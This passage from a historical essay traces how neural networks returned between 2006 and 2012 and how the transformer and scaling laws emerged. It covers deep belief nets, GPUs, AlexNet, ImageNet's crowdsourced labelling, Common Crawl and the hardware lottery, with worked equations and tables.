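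Bayesian networks came from both fields. An AI researcher and two statisticians worked on the same problem, and each side used the other's results. Support vector machines are harder to categorize. Vapnik's theory came from outside American machine learning, but he had worked on teaching machines to classify since the 1960s, and he needed colleagues who worked on neural networks to turn the theory into a practical method. Decision trees came separately from Breiman's group and from Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist who had learned the idea from a psychologist.

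The 1990s are better described as machine learning insiders borrowing statistical tools than as a takeover by statisticians. The strongest objection is that many of the ideas came from outside, since Bayes' rule and expectation-maximisation belong to probability and statistics whoever uses them. But if Breiman was right, most statisticians were not trying to solve the problems for which machine learning researchers wanted these tools.

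## Who revived neural networks between 2006 and 2012?

Most machine learning researchers gave up neural networks for support vector machines and Bayesian methods in the late 1990s. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt, three researchers at Microsoft, wrote in 2003 that the organisers of NIPS, the field's main conference, had noticed a pattern in its submissions. Papers with "neural networks" in the title had a lower chance of acceptance. (The N in NIPS stood for "neural".)

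Hinton kept working on neural networks in Toronto, and Schmidhuber's group did the same in Lugano, Switzerland. LeCun continued at New York University, where he moved in 2003, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories, continued in Montreal. By 2012 these groups had beaten the established methods in speech and image recognition by using networks of many layers, an approach now called deep learning.

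### One layer at a time

Backpropagation had disappointed people partly because it trained deep networks badly. At each hidden layer it multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope $h(1-h)$, which is at most 0.25. In a chain of single units with weights of 1, passing back through six hidden layers shrinks the signal to less than a four-thousandth of its size, so the first layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber, analysed the problem in 1991.

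In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) first trained the layers of a network separately. They began with a restricted Boltzmann machine that learned from images of handwritten digits without labels. Its visible units were the 784 pixels of an image, and it had 500 hidden units. They then froze its weights and ran every image through it, turning each one into a pattern over the hidden units. A second machine, also with 500 hidden units, learned from those patterns. A third, with 2,000 hidden units, learned from the second machine's patterns together with the correct labels. Finally, a slower procedure adjusted all the weights at once.

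Their argument for training this way uses a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to an image $v$:

$$\log p(v) \;\ge\; \sum_h Q(h\mid v)\big[\log p(h) + \log p(v\mid h)\big] - \sum_h Q(h\mid v)\log Q(h\mid v)$$

Here $h$ is a pattern over the first hidden layer, and $Q(h\mid v)$ is the probability of that pattern given the image, according to the frozen weights. Because those weights are frozen, only $\log p(h)$ can change. The second machine learns to make the first layer's patterns more probable, which raises that term and therefore the bound. Hinton and colleagues proved this for layers of equal size. Their digit network had layers of unequal size, so the proof motivated their method but did not guarantee that the bound would improve.

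Their deep belief network got 1.25% of 10,000 test digits wrong, against 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.5% for the best ordinary networks trained by backpropagation. It beat the support vector machine by 15 digits. The comparison left out methods with built-in knowledge of images, and Simard's group had already reached 0.4% with a convolutional network. The result mattered because it suggested that deep networks could be trained after all. Bengio and three of his students tested this more directly later that year. A deep network that started from random weights got 2.4% of the digits wrong, and one first trained layer by layer got 1.2%. They also replaced the Boltzmann machines with simple networks that learn to reconstruct their input, and these did nearly as well.

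Hinton still had the brain in mind. In *Learning multiple layers of representation*, a review for cognitive scientists, he objected that backpropagation needs labelled examples and proposed that a network should instead learn to generate its own sensory data. Others had already trained deep networks in stages. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* points to Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a learning method for deep networks in Soviet Ukraine in 1965 and described an eight-layer network in 1971.

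### Speech comes first

In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, applied deep belief networks to speech. They kept the hidden Markov model that had dominated speech recognition since the DARPA contests and replaced only the part that estimates which sound a short slice of the recording contains. Hinton told Galanos that the new version was "only slightly better" than technology that engineers had refined for decades, but that it had a big impact on the field.

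The gains grew with more data. In 2011 a group at Microsoft cut the share of wrong words in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2012 Google had put a neural network into the speech recogniser on Android phones. Hinton's students had helped spread the method as interns at Microsoft, IBM and Google. Speech researchers had spent thirty years on other methods, but they measured their systems by the same error rate, and they switched within about three years.

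### Why researchers dropped the trick

Layer-wise training turned out to matter less than its inventors thought. In a joint paper of 2012, the speech groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that a network with layer-wise training had an error rate of 22.4% on a standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, compared with 23.4% for a network without it. The gain was real, but most of the improvement over older methods had other sources.

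Dan Cireşan, a Romanian computer scientist in Schmidhuber's group, trained deep networks without unsupervised pretraining. In 2010 he and his colleagues used plain backpropagation to train an ordinary network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights on slightly distorted copies of handwritten digits. It misclassified a record-low 0.35% of the test digits. They ran this existing algorithm on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for video games that does many simple calculations at once. In 2011 the group used GPUs to train convolutional networks, and a committee of these won a contest to identify German traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.54%, compared with 1.16% for people.

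Changes to the units also helped. A rectified linear unit outputs

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)$$

so its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is on, and the error signal no longer shrinks by a factor of four or more at every layer. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks of such units did as well without layer-wise training as with it when they had plenty of labelled examples. With the right units, enough labels and faster chips, researchers had little reason to spend time on a separate stage. It kept some use where labels were scarce.

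### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton and Stanford assembled from the web. Her group ran a yearly contest on a subset of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs could make five guesses for each image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which all five were wrong. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 result was only slightly better than the 2010 result.

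*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, now known as AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were Hinton's students at Toronto. Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, some 15 million images. Five networks that used only the contest's own data got 16.4%, and a single network got 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, which is still a lead of almost ten points.

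Few of the ingredients were new.

| Ingredient | Where it came from | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers trained by backpropagation | LeCun, 1989 | Removing any one of the middle layers adds about 2 points to the error on the first guess |
| Training on GPUs | Several groups, including Cireşan's | Training took five to six days on two chips |
| Rectified linear units | Vinod Nair and Hinton, 2010, among others | A small test network learned six times faster |
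| Dropout | Hinton's group, earlier in 2012 | Without it the network overfitted badly |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of images | Common practice | Without them the network overfitted badly |
| Competition between neighbouring detectors | Variant of a method from LeCun's group | 1.2 points off the top-5 error |
| Overlapping pooling regions | A small change to standard pooling | 0.3 points off the top-5 error |

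The last two rows, which are the closest to original contributions, add up to about 1.5 points. Koch and Peterson conclude that AlexNet was not theoretically novel, and describe it as LeCun's 1989 network grown from 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. This seems right about the theory, but it understates the engineering. Krizhevsky wrote unusually fast code for convolution on GPUs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with networks of that size using the older, smooth units. They also skipped layer-wise training "to simplify our experiments", although they expected it to help.

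Krizhevsky presented the result to vision researchers in Florence that October. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun afterwards called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Others wondered whether the approach would work beyond labelling whole images, and over the next year or two they found that it did. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013 while research on rival methods stayed flat. Vision researchers had spent their careers designing features by hand, such as detectors for particular arrangements of edges, but most stopped within a few years. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* welcomes the success of neural networks but complains that work on anything else has become hard to publish.

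### Had their own field sidelined them?

Neural network researchers have often described how major conferences turned their work away. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group about five years earlier because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In his Turing Award lecture, Hinton said that a NIPS committee turned down a deep learning paper because it had already accepted one, and that a reviewer told Bengio neural networks had no place at a machine learning conference. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also say that NIPS rejected their proposal for a deep learning workshop in 2007, so they held their own nearby.

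The winners had a motive to remember these slights, but some people on the other side agree with their account. In 2012 Li thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, has said that he was a sceptic, and that he told Hinton to try the real photographs vision researchers used if he wanted to convince them.

But these researchers were established. Hinton had founded a neuroscience unit at University College London, belonged to the Royal Society and held a Canada Research Chair. LeCun had a named professorship, and IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, lists him as a scientific adviser in *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012). The institute had let him, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford run a summer school on deep learning that year. Banks had used LeCun's networks to read checks in the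 1990s, and Understanding AI repeats a claim from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that the networks once read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States. DARPA began a programme called Deep Learning in 2009.

They also controlled some of the venues where they published. KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) notes that LeCun ran a yearly workshop at Snowbird, Utah, from 1986 to 2012, before he and Bengio founded ICLR. Hinton's 2006 paper appeared in *Neural Computation*, a journal his old collaborator Sejnowski had started, and LeCun was the editor who handled it. Even NIPS published Bengio's experiments in 2006 and AlexNet in 2012.

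So the field respected these researchers but not their approach. Whether this was unjust depends on what sceptics should have believed at the time. Between 2006 and 2008, deep networks got their best results on small images of digits, which vision researchers did not consider a serious test. Hinton himself shared the sceptics' view that plain backpropagation did not work well in deep networks. He and they turned out to be wrong because nobody had yet tried it with enough labelled data and computation. The sceptics' case is weaker when it comes to the vision reviewers' rejection of LeCun's paper. The reviewers objected to learned features on principle, and no benchmark result could have answered that objection.

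Whether these researchers were outsiders also depends on which field had sidelined them. The harshest rejections came from computer vision, where Hinton and his students were relative newcomers, and they published AlexNet at a machine learning conference. Vision researchers could fairly describe the 2012 shift as the work of outsiders from a neighbouring field. LeCun is harder to place, because he had worked on image recognition since the 1980s and had also published at vision conferences.

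### Converts and funders

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Artificial intelligence | Computer science, Toronto | 34 years on neural networks, to 2006 | *Neural Computation* | Boltzmann machines |
| Bengio | Computer science | Computer science, Montreal | Nearly 20 years | NIPS | Hinton's layer-wise training |
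| LeCun | Computer science | New York University | Nearly 30 years, to 2012 | Machine learning and vision conferences | His own network of 1989 |
| Dahl and Mohamed | Graduate students | Computer science, Toronto | About a year on speech | NIPS workshop | Deep belief networks |
| Cireşan | Computer science | Schmidhuber's institute, Lugano | A year or two | *Neural Computation* | Backpropagation and GPUs |
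| Krizhevsky and Sutskever | Graduate students in computer science | Computer science, Toronto | About three years on images (Krizhevsky) | NIPS | Convolutional networks |

People who had moved from other fields played little part in the revival. Hinton's first degree was in psychology, but he had been working on neural networks since 1972. Hinton and LeCun had credentials in the field, but these overstate how much it had taught them, because they had largely taught themselves the approach. Hinton told Galanos that he had never sat an examination in AI or computer science. LeCun recalls in an interview for the podcast *Machine Learning* that his doctoral adviser worked on neither neural networks nor machine learning, and agreed to sign the paperwork because LeCun seemed clever enough.

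Outside money had a clearer role. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, agreed to fund his proposed programme on neural computation and perception. The programme paid for regular meetings of computer scientists, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists, including LeCun and Bengio. The institute supports long-term work across disciplines, so the programme did not depend on the approval of machine learning reviewers. The title slide of Hinton's talk *An efficient way to learn deep generative models* lists the institute above his university.

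CIFAR's funding was small, a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and AlexNet needed only two graphics cards made for video games. CIFAR probably mattered more for keeping a scattered group in touch and giving their students some reason to think the subject had a future. Insiders had sometimes supported neural network research too. Hinton recalls that Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but wasn't certain, and believed that a department as large as Carnegie Mellon's should have one person working on them. Cireşan's group in Lugano, which was not part of the Canadian programme, had shown before AlexNet what backpropagation could do on a GPU. So neural networks would probably have come back without CIFAR, though perhaps not through Toronto.

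## What did data collectors, chip makers and toolmakers contribute?

Hinton's group won the 2012 ImageNet contest using photographs that Fei-Fei Li had collected without neural networks in mind and graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Later networks also relied on free software and on text that strangers had posted on the web.

### A dictionary with pictures

George Miller, a Princeton psychologist, wanted to know how people store tens of thousands of words and find the right one almost at once. He supposed that the mind links words with related meanings. In experiments that supported this idea, people recalled "house" faster if they had just seen "dwelling". In 1985 he began to build WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a dog and a carnivore. *In the hallways of Princeton,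 a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that the linguist Christiane Fellbaum joined him in 1987 and had worked on WordNet for twenty years when Li moved into the office next to hers.

Li had a first degree in physics and a Caltech doctorate in electrical engineering. One of her two doctoral advisers was a neuroscientist, and her thesis, *Visual Recognition* (Li, 2005), combined computer models with experiments on human observers. Irving Biederman, a psychologist on her thesis committee, had estimated that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. The most popular dataset for object recognition at the time covered twenty. Li decided to find photographs for every WordNet noun that a photograph can illustrate.

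In 2007 a mentor told Fei-Fei Li that she had taken her idea for ImageNet "way too far", Understanding AI reports. Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on ImageNet, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people saw no intellectual interest in collecting data. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022), Li calls her focus on data "fairly contrarian". These accounts all come from people who turned out to be right, and Li was less alone than they suggest. By 2008 a group at MIT had searched the web for every noun in WordNet and collected 80 million tiny images, but nobody had checked them, and at most a quarter showed the noun searched for.

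### Fifty thousand labellers

Li's team did want people to check the images. In their slides *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), Li and her student Jia Deng give the calculation that nearly ended the project. They had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, wanted three people to check every image, and assumed that a person could judge two a second:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

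Labelling ImageNet's images would have taken one person 19 years of working around the clock. The ImageNet team considered letting a program do some of the sorting, but decided that a dataset made this way could be no better than the best algorithms of the day. Instead they used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the images over roughly three years. Koch and Peterson point out that the site let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some researchers have since said they regret.

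To build ImageNet, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each category's name to several image search engines, in English and four other languages, because only about 10% of the results for a typical query were correct. Workers then read a definition and marked the images that matched it. Some categories needed more votes than others. If two workers said that an image showed a cat and nobody disagreed, the probability that it did was 97%. For a Burmese cat it was 83%, and a third vote raised it only to 90%. The team therefore collected at least ten votes on a sample of images from each category to estimate how reliable the workers' votes were, then gathered votes on each remaining image until its label reached a set probability of being correct. When other people checked a sample of mammals and vehicles, 99.7% of the labels were right.

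The 2009 ImageNet paper described 3.2 million images, and the finished collection has 14,197,122 in 21,841 categories. The paper's experiments mainly labelled new images by finding similar ones, and none used neural networks. Li and Deng list the return of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes". They also say that few researchers had used WordNet's hierarchy and that most trained on about a million of the images. Miller's theory of how the mind organises words therefore did little for computer vision. ImageNet did take its long list of things to collect images of from WordNet, and the reason for making the list so long came from psychology.

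### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

If $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ in one layer of a neural network, and $x_{ib}$ is the value of input $i$ in example $b$, then the total input to unit $j$ for that example is

$$z_{jb} = \sum_{i} w_{ji}\,x_{ib}$$

Computing all the totals $z_{jb}$ is one matrix multiplication. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, there are a million totals and a billion multiplications. No total depends on any other, so a chip with hundreds of small processors can work on hundreds of them at once. The backward pass of backpropagation is also mostly matrix multiplication, using the same weights with rows and columns swapped.

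Moving numbers between memory and processor often takes longer than multiplying them. Here the chip needs only two million different numbers, a million weights and a million inputs, and uses each a thousand times. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores designed for long sequences of varied instructions, in which each step may depend on the one before. Drawing a video game scene doesn't require that flexibility. A graphics chip (GPU) multiplies the coordinates of every corner of every object by a small matrix, then runs the same short program for each pixel.

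Before 2006, anyone who wanted a graphics chip to do other arithmetic had to present the numbers as image data. Nvidia's CUDA, announced that year, let programmers write ordinary code for the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped that scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation, and Understanding AI says he wasn't specifically thinking about neural networks. But Ian Buck, who led the work on CUDA, had already worked on them. In 2005 he and two Microsoft researchers, Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard, reported that a graphics chip trained a small neural network more than three times as fast as a CPU.

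Later measurements were more impressive. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training deep belief networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a two-core CPU, which cut the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Such figures depend on how well the researchers wrote the CPU program. In 2010 engineers at Intel, which sold CPUs, compared carefully tuned programs of many kinds and found that GPUs were on average only 2.5 times faster. The gap for neural networks was still large. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in unlabelled images. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that a team matched this a year later with four GPUs. The team's own paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, which is still less than a thousandth as many processors as Google used.

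Investors disliked CUDA. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, though most shares fell that year. Downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. In 2009, Hinton told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

### Other people's software and text

Until the 1990s, most AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical expressions but are awkward for neural networks. Neural network researchers wrote their own programs in lower-level languages and worked out the derivatives by hand for every new design.

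Automatic differentiation libraries spared researchers from working out derivatives by hand. A researcher writes only the forward calculation, and the library computes the derivatives using the procedure from Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors. Theano, which Bengio's group in Montreal released in the late 2000s, combined automatic differentiation with code for graphics chips, and Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch later brought it to most of the field. The idea came from numerical analysis, but the people who built the libraries were mostly machine learning researchers who wanted them for their own work.

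The text used to train language models came from further outside the field. Nobody has to label it, because the model learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Wikipedia's volunteers began writing in 2001. In 2007 Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had sold an advertising company to Google, founded Common Crawl, a charity that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that 60% of the text in the training mix for their model GPT-3 came from Common Crawl and 3% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up only about 0.6% of the text they had collected, but they used it several times over because they thought it was better than most of the web. They also included it among the examples of good writing used to train a program to choose which web pages to keep.

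OpenAI could have managed without Common Crawl, since it had built a smaller collection from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google had already copied the web for its search engine. Common Crawl's free copy mattered most to groups that could not afford to make their own.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the delay in accepting deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but CPUs were badly suited to them, and the specialised computers of the 1980s mostly favoured LISP and Prolog. She thinks symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it fitted those tools. Engineers did build chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but too few people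 bought them to pay for the next version.

"Lottery" slightly exaggerates the luck. Hinton and others were already arguing in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel computers, so there was reason to expect that parallel chips would suit them. The lucky part was that video game players paid for the chips' development.

Hooker also thinks the lottery continues. In 2017 Hinton's group proposed capsule networks, designed to keep track of how an object's parts fit together. Two Google engineers found that they ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. An unusual design therefore takes longer to test now, but this doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on other hardware. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

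Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it gained more than any rival from large datasets and fast chips. In their account, benchmarks turned this advantage into dominance. In the 1980s and 1990s, machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly reported accuracy alone. Once a paper needed a record score to get published, the safest plan was to enlarge the model that held the record.

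They rely on their own interviews and publication counts, which show that work on rival methods stayed level after 2012. The counts are based on keywords in 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats the argument but says that the older methods "rapidly faded away", which is true only of their share of a growing field.

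Koch and Peterson also say that other methods could not exploit graphics chips to the same extent, but in 2008 a Berkeley group used one to train support vector machines up to 35 times faster. The amount of data was a bigger problem for these machines. They usually compare examples in pairs, and 1.2 million photographs make about 720 billion pairs. Simpler versions avoid the pairs but depend on hand-designed features. Neural networks learned their own features and kept improving as the data grew, which is an intellectual advantage, though not a recent discovery.

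In 2020 Hooker doubted that the race to build bigger models could last, and cited an estimate that training GPT-3 had cost over $12 million. The race has continued so far. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025, though some of this will pay for things other than AI. Nvidia's market value was less than $10 billion in 2012. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company had taken in $96.2 billion in a single quarter, $89 billion of it from data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, nearly two million times the power of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet.

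Spending on neural networks has led chip makers to design hardware specifically for them, so a rival approach would be at a disadvantage. This makes it harder for anyone outside a few companies to show that a different idea works at full scale.

### Cause or condition?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
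| Miller | Psychology | Psychology, Princeton | About five years, to 1990 | Lexicography journal | Theory of how people remember words |
| Li | Electrical engineering | Computer science, Princeton, then Stanford | Over two years on ImageNet | Vision conference | WordNet and estimates from psychology |
| Buck | Computer science | Nvidia | A few years, starting in his doctorate | Commercial product | Parallel programming |
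| Elbaz | Engineering and economics (bachelor's degree) | Founder, Common Crawl | Unclear | Free archive | Search engines |

Miller and the designers of game chips were outsiders to machine learning by almost any test, but they did not propose any ideas to the field. People who knew its problems had to see how a list of nouns or a graphics card could be useful. Li did this for WordNet, and Simard, Ng and Hinton's students did it for the chips. The suppliers therefore seem to have helped make a paradigm shift possible more than they brought it about.

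Li is harder to classify that way. She set out to move vision researchers' attention from models to data, and the contest she started changed how they judged results. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count entrants from more than fifty institutions. But her post in a computer science department and her publications at the main vision conference made her an insider, though she had taken her sense of scale from psychologists.

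The suppliers probably mattered most in determining when neural networks returned and who brought them back. Without ImageNet, speech recognition would still have switched to neural networks, since it had largely done so by 2012, but vision researchers would have had to wait for another large collection of labelled photographs. Without cheap graphics cards, Google could still have trained large networks on thousands of CPUs, but two students in Toronto could not have.

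## Who made the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models?

By 2014 researchers in speech and image recognition had adopted neural networks, and several groups were trying them on translation. These groups used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a summary of the sentence so far, stored as a fixed-length list of numbers. One network turned an English sentence into such a summary, and a second turned the summary into French.

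The summary has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why long sentences came out badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau was a master's student in Bremen, and Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were at Montreal. Their network kept a separate list of numbers $h_j$ for every source word $j$ and mixed these lists afresh for each word $i$ of the translation:

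$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant source word $j$ is to output word $i$. A small network computes it, and backpropagation trains that network along with the rest of the model. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bahdanau and his colleagues called the mechanism attention. When their network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the largest weight for "zone" fell on "Area". The largest weight then moved back through "Economic" to "European", because French puts the words in the opposite order.

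IBM's translation systems had also matched words between languages, but they treated each match as an unknown to be inferred. Attention allows partial matches, so a network translating "the man" as "l'homme" can use both English words to choose the article, which depends on the noun.

BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with human versions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, an older type of statistical system, scored 33.3. On sentences that contained only words in the network's limited vocabulary, the network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6, although Moses had also trained on an extra 418 million words of French.

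### Attention without recurrence

A recurrent network can't start on the twentieth word of a sentence until it has finished the nineteenth, so it leaves much of a graphics chip idle. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on language at Google, thought attention could replace recurrence altogether. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that did this, called the transformer.

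In a transformer, each word draws on the other words of its own sentence. The network multiplies the word's current list of numbers by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one word and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second, and the value is what it receives. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

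$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. Take the three words "the river bank", with $d_k = 4$. Suppose the query for "bank" is $(1,1,0,2)$, and that the first number of each value stands for water and the second for money.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
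| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The new representation of "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, $(0.91, 0.24)$. Its own value was equally about water and money, and "river" has shifted it towards water. The numbers in a trained network rarely have such neat meanings. The other two words go through the same steps at the same time, because no word's calculation needs another's result.

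Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. Without it, the weight on "river" would be 0.87. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers, for which random dot products have a standard deviation of 8, so without scaling one word would often take nearly all the weight. The slope of the softmax is then close to zero, so backpropagation produces very small gradients.

The transformer runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, so that a word can draw on different words for different purposes. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds sine and cosine values that mark each position. For a 50-word sentence and lists of 512 numbers, an attention layer needs about 1.3 million basic operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. Attention loses this advantage on long texts because the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the length.

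The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for the best previous system, which combined several networks. On English to French, the transformer scored 41.8 after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics chips. The best previous combination of networks had scored 41.3 with about fifty times as much computation. A smaller transformer, trained for 12 hours, beat every earlier system on German but not on French.

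### The eight authors

| Author | Training | Post | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Doctorate in computer science, on translation | Google Brain | First working models, with Polosukhin |
| Noam Shazeer | Bachelor's degree | Google Brain | Scaled attention, parallel attention, position signals |
| Niki Parmar | Master's degree in computer science | Google Research | Tests of many variants |
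| Jakob Uszkoreit | Computer science; gave up a planned doctorate | Google Research | The proposal to drop recurrence |
| Llion Jones | Master's degree | Google Research | The first code base |
| Aidan Gomez | Undergraduate, Toronto | Intern, Google Brain | Faster software, with Kaiser |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Doctorate in theoretical computer science | Google Brain | Faster software |
| Illia Polosukhin | Degree from Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute | Google Research, until early 2017 | First working models |

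Only two of the eight had doctorates, but all had trained in computing or a related field and worked for a company that wanted better translation and search. Uszkoreit had been thinking about attention within a sentence since about 2014. His collaborators on an earlier paper were content to use the method in Google's products, and his father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted that it could replace recurrence. Another colleague at Google told Jones he wasn't sure it would work.

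The doubts had some basis, since the first transformers only matched the best recurrent networks. They improved after Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined the team and rewrote the code. The team then removed one component after another to find out which were necessary. The researchers did not have to wait for the field to accept them. One NIPS reviewer was very favourable, one was favourable and one called the paper OK. When the team presented it that December, Sepp Hochreiter, who had helped invent the most successful kind of recurrent network, came over to praise it.

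### Learning curves before OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever had by then left Google for OpenAI, where he suggested that Alec Radford try the transformer. Radford trained one to predict the next word in a large body of text, and this became the first GPT model. Larger versions did better but cost more, so OpenAI needed to know how much improvement more money would buy.

Researchers at Bell Laboratories had asked a similar question in 1993. Corinna Cortes and four colleagues, including Vapnik and the physicists Sara Solla and Larry Jackel, wanted to avoid spending weeks training a classifier that would turn out to be poor. They trained each candidate on small samples and fitted the curve

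$$E(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}$$

where $E(n)$ is the error after $n$ examples, $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls. They then extended the curve to predict which candidate would do best on the full dataset. This is already a scaling law in data, though for networks that were tiny by later standards.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu did the same for modern networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Joel Hestness had a doctorate in computer science and had specialised in computer architecture. His group divided large training sets into samples that doubled in size, starting in some cases from 0.1% of the data, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics chip time. In translation, language modelling, image classification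 and speech recognition, the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. In speech recognition the exponent was about 0.30, so a doubling removed 19% of the error. For models that predict words the exponent was only 0.066, so a doubling removed 4.4%, and halving the loss would take nearly 39,000 times as much data.

Theorists, including some who used methods from statistical physics, had predicted power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, but none of them explained Baidu's figures. Hestness and colleagues also found that two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent, and that a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. They contrasted the search for new designs, which often depends on "unreliable epiphany", with the lower risk of adding data and computation.

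### Ten times the compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They found three power laws for the loss $L$:

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

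$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $C$ the amount of computation, or compute. Each law holds only when the other quantities are not limiting the loss. Using ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11% ($10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$).

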